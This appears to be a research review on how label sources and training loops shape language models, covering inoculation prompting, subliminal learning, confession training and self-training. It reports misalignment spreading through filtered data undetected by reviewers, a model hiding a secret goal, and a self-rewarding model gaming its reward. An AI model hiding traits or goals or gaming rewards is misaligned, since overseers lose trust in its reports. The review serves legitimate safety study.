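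A model can learn such a condition without any description of where the answers came from. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. The word "fish" was present whenever the poison was, though it doesn't explain why a recipe is poisonous. An inoculation prompt is also present whenever the bad behavior is, so some of its effect may come from serving as a marker.

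According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts bring a behavior back most strongly when they put the network into an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces. Similarity between internal states predicted a prompt's strength better than similarity between the texts did. Two prompts can presumably produce similar internal states even if a person would read them as opposites.

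The method can still be worth using. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 report by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that it cut broad misbehavior by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning, where training that rewarded cheating had caused the misbehavior. Dubiński and colleagues also find that it often lowers the rate of misbehavior when a trigger is present. But a good score on ordinary test questions is weak evidence of how a model will behave on prompts that resemble its training prompts.

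### Learned trust in a source

An inoculation prompt uses words the model already understands. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) instead used random strings, so any meaning the strings had for the model had to come from the experiment's training.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave famous people made-up aliases and fine-tuned a language model in two stages. The first stage contained questions and answers about the aliases, along with definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases. Some had the first tag and some had the second, but all were correct. The researchers then asked the model questions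 about the new aliases.

The model did better on aliases whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with fresh tags. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it made less use of the unreliable ones when answering questions.

Both routes are involved here. The tag is in the input, but it has an effect only because of how the first stage changed the weights. If the two tags had swapped roles in the first stage, the model should have learned more about the other set of aliases from the same second-stage file.

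A possible mechanism is that the first stage changes how training on one text affects predictions about another. If **g** is the gradient for a definition and **q** the gradient for a related question, a small training step of size η on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

−η (**g** · **q**)

The definition helps with the question only if their gradients point in similar directions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the gradients before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, and found them more closely aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. They do not know why. The effect weakened when each training step averaged over more examples, as one of their hypotheses predicts, but overall performance also fell.

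A model can rely too heavily on a source that is usually right. When a tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a given definition fitted the answers in its training data. When the tags were right half the time, they made no difference. By analogy, a model that had learned to rely on a panel of lawyers might follow the panel's occasional bad verdict despite other evidence against it.

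The result may come from distrust as much as from trust. When the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, definitions with a brand-new tag worked even better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. Training on both stages together reversed that order. The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and grew with size, though it also appeared in a small model trained from scratch and in an image network. All of these experiments used artificial data, and nobody has shown that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to learn more from a label marked as the product of a debate.

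### Documents that come before the labels

Testing the second route alone requires keeping the fine-tuning data fixed, including the prompts, and changing only the training that came before. Tan and colleagues did this on a small scale. They first trained a model to answer in German when its prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers under the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish under the Bob prompt. Without the first stage, the same fine-tuning made the model answer in German under the Bob prompt too. That model had never learned to answer in Spanish as Bob, but this can't fully explain the difference. A model that had learned to do so also switched to German under the Bob prompt when it was fine-tuned on German answers under an ordinary prompt about a helpful assistant.

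O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried the idea with a 120-billion-parameter model. They invented a token for a "quarantine" mode and trained the model on about 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems misbehave in quarantine mode for research purposes and act normally otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice about money, medicine and extreme sports, using a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode, and tested it without the token.

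The model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning and prompts but had not been given the documents. On broader tests of misbehavior, the rates were 17% and 41%. The comparison is imperfect because the mode's name was a single new token for the first model and several ordinary tokens for the second.

The content of the documents accounts for only part of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues also tried documents in which the mode made the AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing. On average, these lowered risky advice by about 9 percentage points and broader misbehavior by about 13. The documents about unsafe behavior lowered them by about 31 and 20 points. Results varied with model size, with little benefit at 30 billion weights and mixed results at 550 billion. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no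 special documents, worked at least as well in most comparisons.

The boundary around the mode was also leaky. These are the rates when the test prompt told the model that it was in some other mode, written in ordinary English:

| Mode named in the test prompt | Risky advice | Broader misbehavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

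Before the model trained on the harmful advice, all four prompts gave rates of 2% or less. In related experiments with reinforcement learning, a prompt that negated the quarantine instruction often brought out the misbehavior too. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the boundary follows the token more than its meaning in context. English synonyms for the token also often worked, so meaning seems to have some influence, but the strength of these effects varied widely between runs.

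More documents did not make the boundary firmer. In a separate series of runs, risky advice was lowest, at 26%, with 300 million tokens of documents, and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect what other researchers call negation neglect, in which models trained on documents fail to learn the negations and conditions in them. Every document both describes bad behavior and restricts it to one mode, and with enough repetition the description may outweigh the restriction. Similarly, if a developer writes documents warning that a certain labeler overlooks contradictions between distant clauses, the model might learn that habit from the examples without learning the warning.

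## Labels written by a model related to the learner

A model can pick up a trait from labels that never mention the trait, if a closely related model wrote them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model, the *teacher*, a system prompt such as "You love owls" and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the *student*, on the remaining answers, without the prompt about owls. After fine-tuning, the student named owls as its favorite animal much more often than before.

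The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a GPT-4.1 student mentioned its teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favorite mentioned the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers doesn't by itself produce the preference.

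Students also became misaligned after training on numbers from a misaligned teacher, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened when students trained on a misaligned teacher's written reasoning about mathematics problems, although the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked harmless. Neither language models asked to find the teachers' traits in the data nor the researchers who read many examples could reliably detect them.

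*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out a limitation of the favorite-animal tests. A student that keeps saying "owl" may have acquired the teacher's preference for owls, or only the concept of owls.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5. The effect did occur between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

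### Same meaning, different tokens

The students differ because the owl teacher and the teacher with no favorite wrote different numbers, even though both sets look equally meaningless to a human reader. The third premise of the screening-off argument therefore fails here, so the result is not a counterexample to it. If a person had typed exactly the same file as the owl teacher, the student would have learned the same preference from it.

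The difference can be too small for a reader to notice. Suppose the owl prompt raises the probability of the number 417 from 0.1% to 0.12% at every position. In a file of 100,000 numbers, 417 then appears about 120 times instead of 100. Training can still pick up this difference because it adds up the gradients from all 100,000 numbers.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, came close to directly testing labels from a different source. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers. Then they took answers from a model without the bias and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts, so no model with the bias had written the resulting sequences. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in three versions of Pythia, a small open language model, but only 5% to 36% in four models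 from another family, OLMo. Tang and colleagues note that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers had sharply reduced transfer in larger chat models, so the order of the numbers must matter more than their frequencies in those models.

The distinction also applies to meaningful written labels. "Clause 12 contradicts clause 40" and "Clauses 12 and 40 are inconsistent" give a lawyer the same information, but their tokens differ, so they produce different gradients. Checking that two labelers' answers mean the same thing therefore does not show that they will train the same model. One-word verdicts such as "faulty" and "sound" avoid this problem.

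### One step from shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about why imitation can transfer a trait. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student on any output of the teacher for one sufficiently small gradient step moves it towards the teacher, whatever the inputs. The exception is a degenerate case in which the step moves the student neither towards nor away from the teacher.

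The main idea takes a few lines. Let the student have the starting weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + **v**, where **v** is a small change from the teacher's own training. For a given input, let *J* be the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J***v**. If the student takes a step of size η on the squared difference, its weights change by

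**d** = 2η *J*ᵀ*J***v**

The product of this change with the teacher's is

**d** · **v** = 2η |*J***v**|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. The product is zero only if the teacher's training had no first-order effect on its outputs for this input.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student each have two weights that start at 0. Each model's score for "owl" is 2*w*₁ + *w*₂, and its score for the number 417 is *w*₁ − *w*₂. Training on owls moves the teacher's weights to 0.2 and 0.1. This raises its owl score to 0.5 and, as a side effect, its score for 417 to 0.1. The student trains only to match the teacher's score for 417. With a step size of 0.1, its weights move to 0.02 and −0.02, and its owl score rises to 0.02.

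Now suppose a student from another family computes its score for 417 as *w*₂ − *w*₁. The same label of 0.1 moves its weights to −0.02 and 0.02, and its owl score falls to −0.02. If the score for 417 depended only on a third weight, the owl score would not change. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) similarly derives that the guarantee has an effect only if the network's features for the two kinds of input depend on shared weights.

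The theorem covers less than the experiments. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result, because later steps start from weights that teacher and student no longer share. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt, so **v** was zero. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's prompt acts roughly like adding a fixed vector to the network's internal activations, and that during fine-tuning the student learns to add a similar vector without the prompt.

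Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many training steps. They used a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student, which started from the same weights, saw only images of random noise and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs. The student then classified real digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

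The student's gradient pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit classification on 78% of steps. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component whenever it was positive, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the small alignment caused the transfer, at least in this network.

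### Do teacher and student need the same starting weights?

The theorem gives a condition under which transfer happens, but it doesn't rule out transfer under other conditions. The main evidence that a shared start is *necessary* is the failures of transfer between model families. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that if a preference for owls affects numbers through essentially random features of the network, a student can link the numbers to owls only if it has the same features, and that training on similar data would not create them.

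Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Learning Through Noise*. They also used digit networks with extra outputs, and gave the student new random weights in different layers. With new weights in both hidden layers, the student still learned to classify digits if there were enough extra outputs. Even a student with a different architecture learned. But accuracy stayed at chance when they replaced the final layer that turns internal features into digit classes. New weights in the layer that produces the extra outputs strongly reduced the effect.

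Brockers and colleagues conclude that teacher and student need compatible output layers. That makes sense for this task, because the student never trains its digit layer and can use it only if its internal features come to resemble the teacher's. They also found that transfer can collapse in very wide networks even when teacher and student share a starting point. A language model has no separate layer for meaningless outputs, since the same layer produces both "owl" and "417". They expect their account to extend to language models but have not tested it there.

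Tang and colleagues tested pairs of language models in which a student was trained on number sequences written by a teacher that preferred a particular animal. The teacher and student shared some properties but not others. The researchers counted the students that gave that animal a higher probability than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

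| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effects in the lower rows are weak but not due to chance. With different starting weights and data order, 5,010 students beat every control, and chance would rarely produce more than about 600. So a shared start is not necessary, though it makes a very large difference. Most of the detailed experiments used models with only 160 million weights. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

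A failure to transfer in one direction is also weak evidence about the reverse direction. Some checkpoints from partway through pretraining were effective teachers but poor students, and swapping the roles of two models could change the transfer a great deal.

In their 2025 summary, Cloud and colleagues wrote that the effect occurs "only" when teacher and student share a base model. Nature Asia's press release on the version published in *Nature* says "mainly" instead, and adds that the mechanism is unclear. According to Tang and colleagues, the *Nature* article reports that transfer failed between independently initialised models. Those failures are compatible with an effect that is usually too small to detect.

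Some transfer between unrelated models may depend on the meaning of the text. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday requests, and a filter removes answers that refer to its preference. The preference still transfers across model families. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that later investigators, both people and language models, could often identify the preference by reading the filtered answers. The meaning of the text therefore probably helps carry the trait in this variant.

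### The fine-tuning method

*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that takes less memory and compute than full fine-tuning. It leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and adds to each one the product of two much thinner matrices. The width of the thin matrices, called the *rank*, limits how many independent directions the change can have.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 13% when tested without one. The researchers concluded that the effect is a fragile product of training settings.

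Feng and colleagues replied that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (step size) for every rank, although low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank rose. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia, so the effect is not specific to LoRA.

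This shows that transfer can happen under full fine-tuning, but not how often it happens in ordinary practice. Among the learning rates that left the student coherent, Feng and colleagues chose the one that gave the strongest preference. A developer would not choose a learning rate that way. But ordinary tests can miss a trait that is already there. In one run in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (2026), an earlier post by Feng, the student almost never answered "cat" for the first thousand steps, though the probability it gave to "cat" rose throughout.

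At higher ranks, training on 25,800 different sequences twice produced stronger transfer than training on 10,000 sequences 40 times. Penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values also strengthened transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that the more varied data and the penalties both favor simple solutions. The amount a student has to memorise grows with the data, as it did with the list of mislabeled contracts, whereas a single preference for cats accounts for a small part of every sequence. But that preference is a short description of the pattern only for a student whose network links cats to the same numbers as the teacher's does.

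### A related model that only selects the data

A model can pass on a trait without writing any of the training text. In *logit-linear selection*, which Feng and colleagues also studied, the data are pairs of responses from an existing dataset, with the preferred response in each pair labeled. The teacher scores each pair by how much more strongly it favors the preferred response with the prompt "You really love owls" than without it. The developer then trains the student on the pairs with the highest scores.

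The texts and labels are unchanged from the original dataset, and the teacher only affects which pairs remain. The student can still acquire the preference for owls. So having people write all the labels doesn't rule out this kind of influence if a model related to the learner then picks which examples to use.

The effect of rank on this transfer is less clear. Feng's post reported that the transfer grew with rank. The later paper found that it was stronger with low-rank adapters than with full fine-tuning, but often about the same across ranks.

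### Training a model to confess its own mistakes

Training data sampled from the learner itself are *on-policy*, and data from any other source are *off-policy*. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li compared the two in a method for making models more honest. The method trains a model on short conversations in which it answers a factual question, wrongly half the time, and then says truthfully whether it lied.

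They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on two versions of these conversations, with the same questions, format and wording. In the off-policy version, each wrong answer was one that GPT-4.1 never gave when they sampled it ten times. In the on-policy version, each was one of GPT-4.1's own mistakes.

The off-policy model became much less reliable. On new factual questions that the original model had answered correctly, it was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the on-policy model. The original model's error rate is given as 9% in the results section and essentially 0% in the introduction.

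For honesty, the order was reversed, and the off-policy model did better. In one test, the system prompt told the model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. Chaurasia and colleagues measured how much more often the model confessed to a mistake when the answer was wrong than when it was correct. The difference was 48 percentage points for the off-policy model and 5 for the on-policy model, which was no better than the original. In another test, the model acted as a tutor with a secret goal, such as getting the user's email address. The off-policy model admitted the goal far more reliably when asked.

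Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations. One was that a model may not learn to confess from its own mistakes if it treats them as correct. They compared training on mistakes that GPT-4.1 gave 13% of the time on average with training on mistakes it gave 65% of the time. The two resulting models were about equally honest in the tutor test, and both were much less honest than the off-policy model.

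Both models rejected 89% of wrong answers that came from elsewhere, which suggests that the on-policy model had not merely learned to reject its own answers. It rejected its own mistakes more often than the other model did (47% against 27%), but its honesty carried over less to other tasks.

The result comes from one model, GPT-4.1, and largely one random seed. Chaurasia and colleagues could not examine the model's internals because it is closed. The result also doesn't separate the effect of the answers' source from the effect of their content. The off-policy and on-policy wrong answers contained different tokens, so a difference between the models trained on them is consistent with the screening-off argument.

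The answers differed in how probable they were before training. With the logarithmic loss, a mistake that the model makes 65% of the time has a loss of about 0.4, one it makes 13% of the time about 2, and an answer with a probability of 0.1% about 7. As with inoculation prompts, less probable answers change the model more, which may explain much of the damage to its factual reliability. It may also partly explain why honesty spread further, because the test of belief compared only the two smaller losses. Chaurasia and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of a belief near zero from that of a foreign source. A developer could try to do so by having another model write wrong answers that the learner already gives fairly often, and checking whether they have the same effect as the learner's own mistakes.

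## Labels that respond to the learner during training

In the confession experiments, the dataset included GPT-4.1's own mistakes but stayed fixed during fine-tuning. In *model-in-the-loop labeling*, the learner's outputs influence its later inputs or labels throughout training. Reinforcement learning and self-play between two debaters both work this way. In reinforcement learning, each reward scores an answer that the current weights produced.

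No fixed dataset *D* exists before such a run. If *D*ₜ is the batch of training data at step *t* and θₜ the weights at that point, then

*D*ₜ = *P*(θₜ, *s*)

θₜ₊₁ = *A*(θₜ, *D*ₜ, *s*)

Each batch now depends on weights that earlier batches changed, so the causal chain from procedure to data to model has become a loop. As with the starting models X and Y, the data depend on the learner, which breaks the second premise of the screening-off argument. The log of batches, together with θ₀ and *s*, still determines the final model. But the log is complete only when the run ends, so a developer cannot check in advance that two procedures will produce the same log.

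### One label that changes the later questions

Suppose a contract is faulty if it gives the buyer more than 90 days to pay. A developer has 127 contracts, with terms of 1 to 127 days. The learner knows that there is a cut-off somewhere, and it always asks about the contract in the middle of the range that is still open. One lawyer answers every question correctly, and another makes a single mistake, on the contract with 80 days:

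| Question | Careful lawyer | Lawyer with one mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64 days: sound | 64 days: sound |
| 2 | 96 days: faulty | 96 days: faulty |
| 3 | 80 days: sound | 80 days: faulty |
| 4 | 88 days: sound | 72 days: sound |
| 5 | 92 days: faulty | 76 days: sound |
| 6 | 90 days: sound | 78 days: sound |
| 7 | 91 days: faulty | 79 days: sound |

After the third question, the two datasets have no contract in common. The first learner finds the right cut-off. The second puts it at 79 days and misjudges the 11 contracts with terms of 80 to 90 days. If both lawyers had instead labeled all 127 contracts, and the learner had picked the cut-off that fits the most labels, the second lawyer's mistake would not have changed the cut-off, because 90 days contradicts only one of that lawyer's labels and 79 days contradicts ten.

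Two procedures that disagree on 0.1% of labels differ on about ten of 10,000 fixed inputs. In a loop, the first disagreement comes after about 1,000 labels on average, and the remaining 9,000 labels may then be for different inputs. Agreement on a fixed set of contracts is therefore weaker evidence about how the procedures would compare in a loop.

### Replaying the log

A developer can test whether the log contains everything that affected the model. She saves every batch in order, including any rewards, and feeds them to a second copy of the learner with the same starting weights and seed. This copy asks no questions and writes no answers of its own. If it ends up with the same weights, apart from rounding noise, the labeling procedure affected the model only through the log. If it doesn't, the log is missing something, such as an engineer's decision to reduce the step size after reading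 the labelers' notes. No one seems to have published this exact test on a language model.

A different learner can train on the same log, but it would have asked different questions. Six of the careful lawyer's seven contracts have terms between 80 and 96 days. They are well chosen for a learner that only needs to find a cut-off in days, but a learner that also needs to find out how price affects the verdict might learn almost nothing about that from them.

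In *active learning*, the learner chooses which inputs people should label, to save money on labels. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace tested whether the resulting datasets suit other models in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018). For text classification and for tagging words in sentences, they had one model choose the examples, then trained a different model on them. The second model often did worse than it would have with a random sample of the same size. This matters because, as they point out, people often keep using labeled data after replacing the model that helped to collect them.

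Those models are old, and the problem seems less severe when the models are more similar. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that data actively chosen with one pretrained transformer can generally be used to train another, although on most datasets the transfer failed for some combinations. Transfer worked better when active learning chose examples in a similar order for both models.

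### An expert who labels the learner's own situations

Fitting the data to one learner's mistakes can also greatly help that learner. In *imitation learning*, a model learns a task with many steps by copying an expert, and each action affects the situation it faces next. If it trains only on recorded demonstrations, its data covers only situations the expert got into. For example, if an expert driver always stays in the middle of the lane, the demonstrations don't show how to get back from the edge of the road.

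Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed how much this costs. Let *T* be the number of steps and ε the probability that the model chooses a different action from the expert's in the situations the expert visits. If each step costs at most 1, the model's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

*T*²ε

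At each of the *T* steps, the model has a probability ε of first going wrong. It may then be in unfamiliar situations for all the remaining steps, which can number nearly *T*. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which allows a mistake at every step.

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation). The first model trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, and the expert records the right action for each situation it gets into. These labels join the dataset, a new model trains on everything collected so far, and the process repeats. If a model's error rate is ε in the situations that it gets into *itself*, its extra cost is at most

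*uT*ε

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake adds to the cost only on the step where it happens, *u* is 1, and the bound for 100 steps with a 1% error rate falls from 100 to 1.

The 100 is a worst case, but the expected number of mistakes can also be large. Suppose a model that computes running parities, as in the four-bit example, gets 1% of the steps wrong when the previous parity is correct. When it works from its own output, a slip makes every later parity wrong until a second slip reverses it. Over 100 steps, about 29 parities are wrong on average, which agrees with a formula that Ross and colleagues quote for a similar example.

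The improvement need not be a factor of 100, because the two bounds use different error rates, and a model may make mistakes more often in the situations its own actions lead to than in the expert's. The advantage also depends on the expert being able to recover from the model's mistakes. If a single wrong action ruins all the remaining steps, as signing a bad contract might, *u* is close to *T* and the advantage disappears. In experiments with a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, DAgger did better than earlier methods.

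DAgger improves the model by changing which situations the expert labels. The expert would choose the same action in a given situation whether or not the learner's behavior had led to it, so the improvement comes from input coverage, and the learner's behavior shows where coverage is missing. The finished dataset would be just as useful to an identical learner that had never acted during training, but a learner that makes different mistakes would get into situations the dataset doesn't include.

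### Rewarded answers and reference answers

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared on-policy and fixed data in language-model training. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. Some copies learned from reference answers, and others from rewards for their own answers to the same prompts. Both methods could reach similar results on the new task, but the copies trained on reference answers lost much of their ability on unrelated tests, while those trained on rewards lost very little.

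Unlike training on reference answers, reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers and pushes the model away from wrong ones. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues tested each without the other on the science questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning. Training on answers from other sources, including wrong answers to avoid, gave results similar to training on ordinary reference answers. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the use of wrong ones.

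Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the trained model and the original on the new task, and on-policy training kept this divergence small. The experiment used a small network that had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind. Suppose the untrained network, shown a 4, answers "4" with a probability of 60%, "6" with 20%, "8" with 10% and odd digits with the remaining 10%. Rewarding every even answer equally can remove the odd answers and scale up the rest, to 67%, 22% and 11%. The divergence is then −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. A labeler who writes "8" for every even digit is also always right, but a network that learns to give that answer every time has a divergence of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3.

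Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the always-correct model with the smallest KL divergence to the original model. Their best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the original model to the trained one, although the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well in the digit experiments.

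Two further experiments show that the benefit does not require labels that respond to the learner. In the first, a network was trained on fixed digit labels, calculated to be the correct ones that would change it least, and it forgot less than a network trained with rewards. In the second, a fresh model fine-tuned on answers from a model that had already finished reinforcement learning matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting. This comes close to a replay test, though the answers came from the finished model and not from the logged batches. Both results fit the screening-off argument, because fixed data with suitable content did at least as well as data that responded to the learner. They also suggest that training on a lawyer's reference answers will do less damage to a model's other abilities if the answers resemble what the model might have written than if they are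 equally accurate but unusual in style.

### A model that votes on its own answers

In DAgger, the learner influences which situations get labels, but an outside expert chooses the labels. In *self-training*, the learner supplies the labels too.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters answer each problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that agreed with it. With two of the three problem sets they trained on, the model did about as well on new problems as one rewarded for matching the true answers, and roughly twice as well as before training. With the third, harder set, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers, but began to fall after 400 to 600 training steps.

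The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which maximized its agreement with itself.

Voting can help or harm, depending on how often the model is right to begin with. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 31 independent attempts is right about 87% of the time, so the rewards mostly favor the correct answer and the model improves. If it starts at 40%, the majority is right only about 13% of the time, and training makes the model worse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that rewarding a model's most likely answer drives the probability of that answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

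Shafayat and colleagues also tried labels that stay fixed during training. They collected the original model's majority answers once and trained on those. Training stayed stable, and the results were comparable to the best results with constantly updated labels. The fixed labels included the original model's mistakes, but the model could no longer earn rewards by giving every problem the same answer. The paper's October 2025 revision is more favorable to updating the labels. It reports that self-training, before it collapsed, improved the model more than training on a fixed teacher's labels did.

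*Co-rewarding* (2025) also suggests that updating the labels can help if it happens slowly. Its method takes labels from a teacher that gradually follows the learner. Training remained stable on two problem sets where simpler forms of self-reward collapsed, and freezing the teacher made the results clearly worse. In one collapsed run, the model reasoned correctly but gave "0" as its final answer because its other attempts agreed on that answer.

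The starting model also matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested rewards based on majority votes and on the model's own confidence, and every model except one ran into trouble when trained for long enough. The exception, a model specialised in mathematics, remained stable with majority votes on mathematics problems but collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), a paper from this month, it is still unsettled when training without outside labels works.

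Developers can limit the damage by checking the model against a small number of true answers. Shafayat and colleagues found that holding back 1% of the problems, with correct labels, was enough for them to judge when to stop training. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, probably because the majority answer is more often right on those.

### Loops that amplify a bias

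The labels a model produces can also reach later models through the internet. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studies a system in which, each round, people add *m* new labels, the current model adds *k*, and a new model then trains on everything collected so far.

In one example, a dataset contains photographs of healthcare workers who could be either nurses or doctors, and nothing in the pictures shows which. Two thirds are labeled "nurse". A model that always gives the more likely answer labels every new photograph "nurse". If the new photographs are added to the dataset and double its size, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that instead samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities keeps the share at 67%.

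Let δ be the largest difference between the bias of a model's answers and the bias of the data it trained on, as measured for the first model. Taori and Hashimoto proved that, if larger datasets do not increase this difference, then the total bias added over any number of rounds is at most

δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*

The multiplier is 5 if the model supplies 80% of the new labels and 2 if it supplies half. The bound remains finite because people keep adding labels that have the original bias. Without those labels, *m* is zero and the bound is no longer finite.

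In one experiment, half of the photographs showed dogs, and the image classifier answered "dog" at close to the same rate. After 90 rounds in which it supplied 80% of the new labels, that rate had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Another experiment used pictures of activities such as cooking, in which 70% of the people were labeled "female". The first model already answered "female" 90% of the time, so δ was about 20 points and the bound allowed the bias to reach 100%. The bias reached 97% after 16 rounds, and 95% even when people supplied half of the new labels.

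Nakkiran and Bansal found that networks can reproduce the noise in their training labels. This can be useful, because the labels such a network produces for its successor have roughly the same error rate as the ones it was trained on. Taori and Hashimoto used this to stabilise a small language model that produced more and more quotation marks with each round. They trained it five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data. The final model used 0.8 quotation marks per text on average, instead of 5.7, but its writing was less coherent and it copied more of its training text.

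More recent work on language models finds that training loops often leave a trait unchanged. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for people. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the first model's outputs, another on the second model's outputs, and so on. The traits mostly persisted or faded. When the outputs were free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait by the researchers' standard, a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale at some stage from the fourth round onwards.

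Amplification also depended on details a developer would hardly notice. With 24 initial examples of superstitious optimism, the trait grew stronger in some runs, but with 26 it almost vanished by the sixth round. Part of that difference may be chance variation between runs. When a trait grew, the answers usually became less coherent, and one of the superstitiously optimistic models ended up writing little except emojis.

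The results changed when Roe and colleagues kept the weights from one round to the next and trained the model on preferences for its latest answers over the original model's. Traits then grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme. When each round started from the original weights, they mostly did not. The result of each round therefore depends on the starting weights as well as the data, as the formula for θₜ₊₁ implies. But the preferences in this experiment always favored the newest answers, which had more of the trait than the original model's. Real users might prefer a little more flattery without continuing to prefer more in every round.

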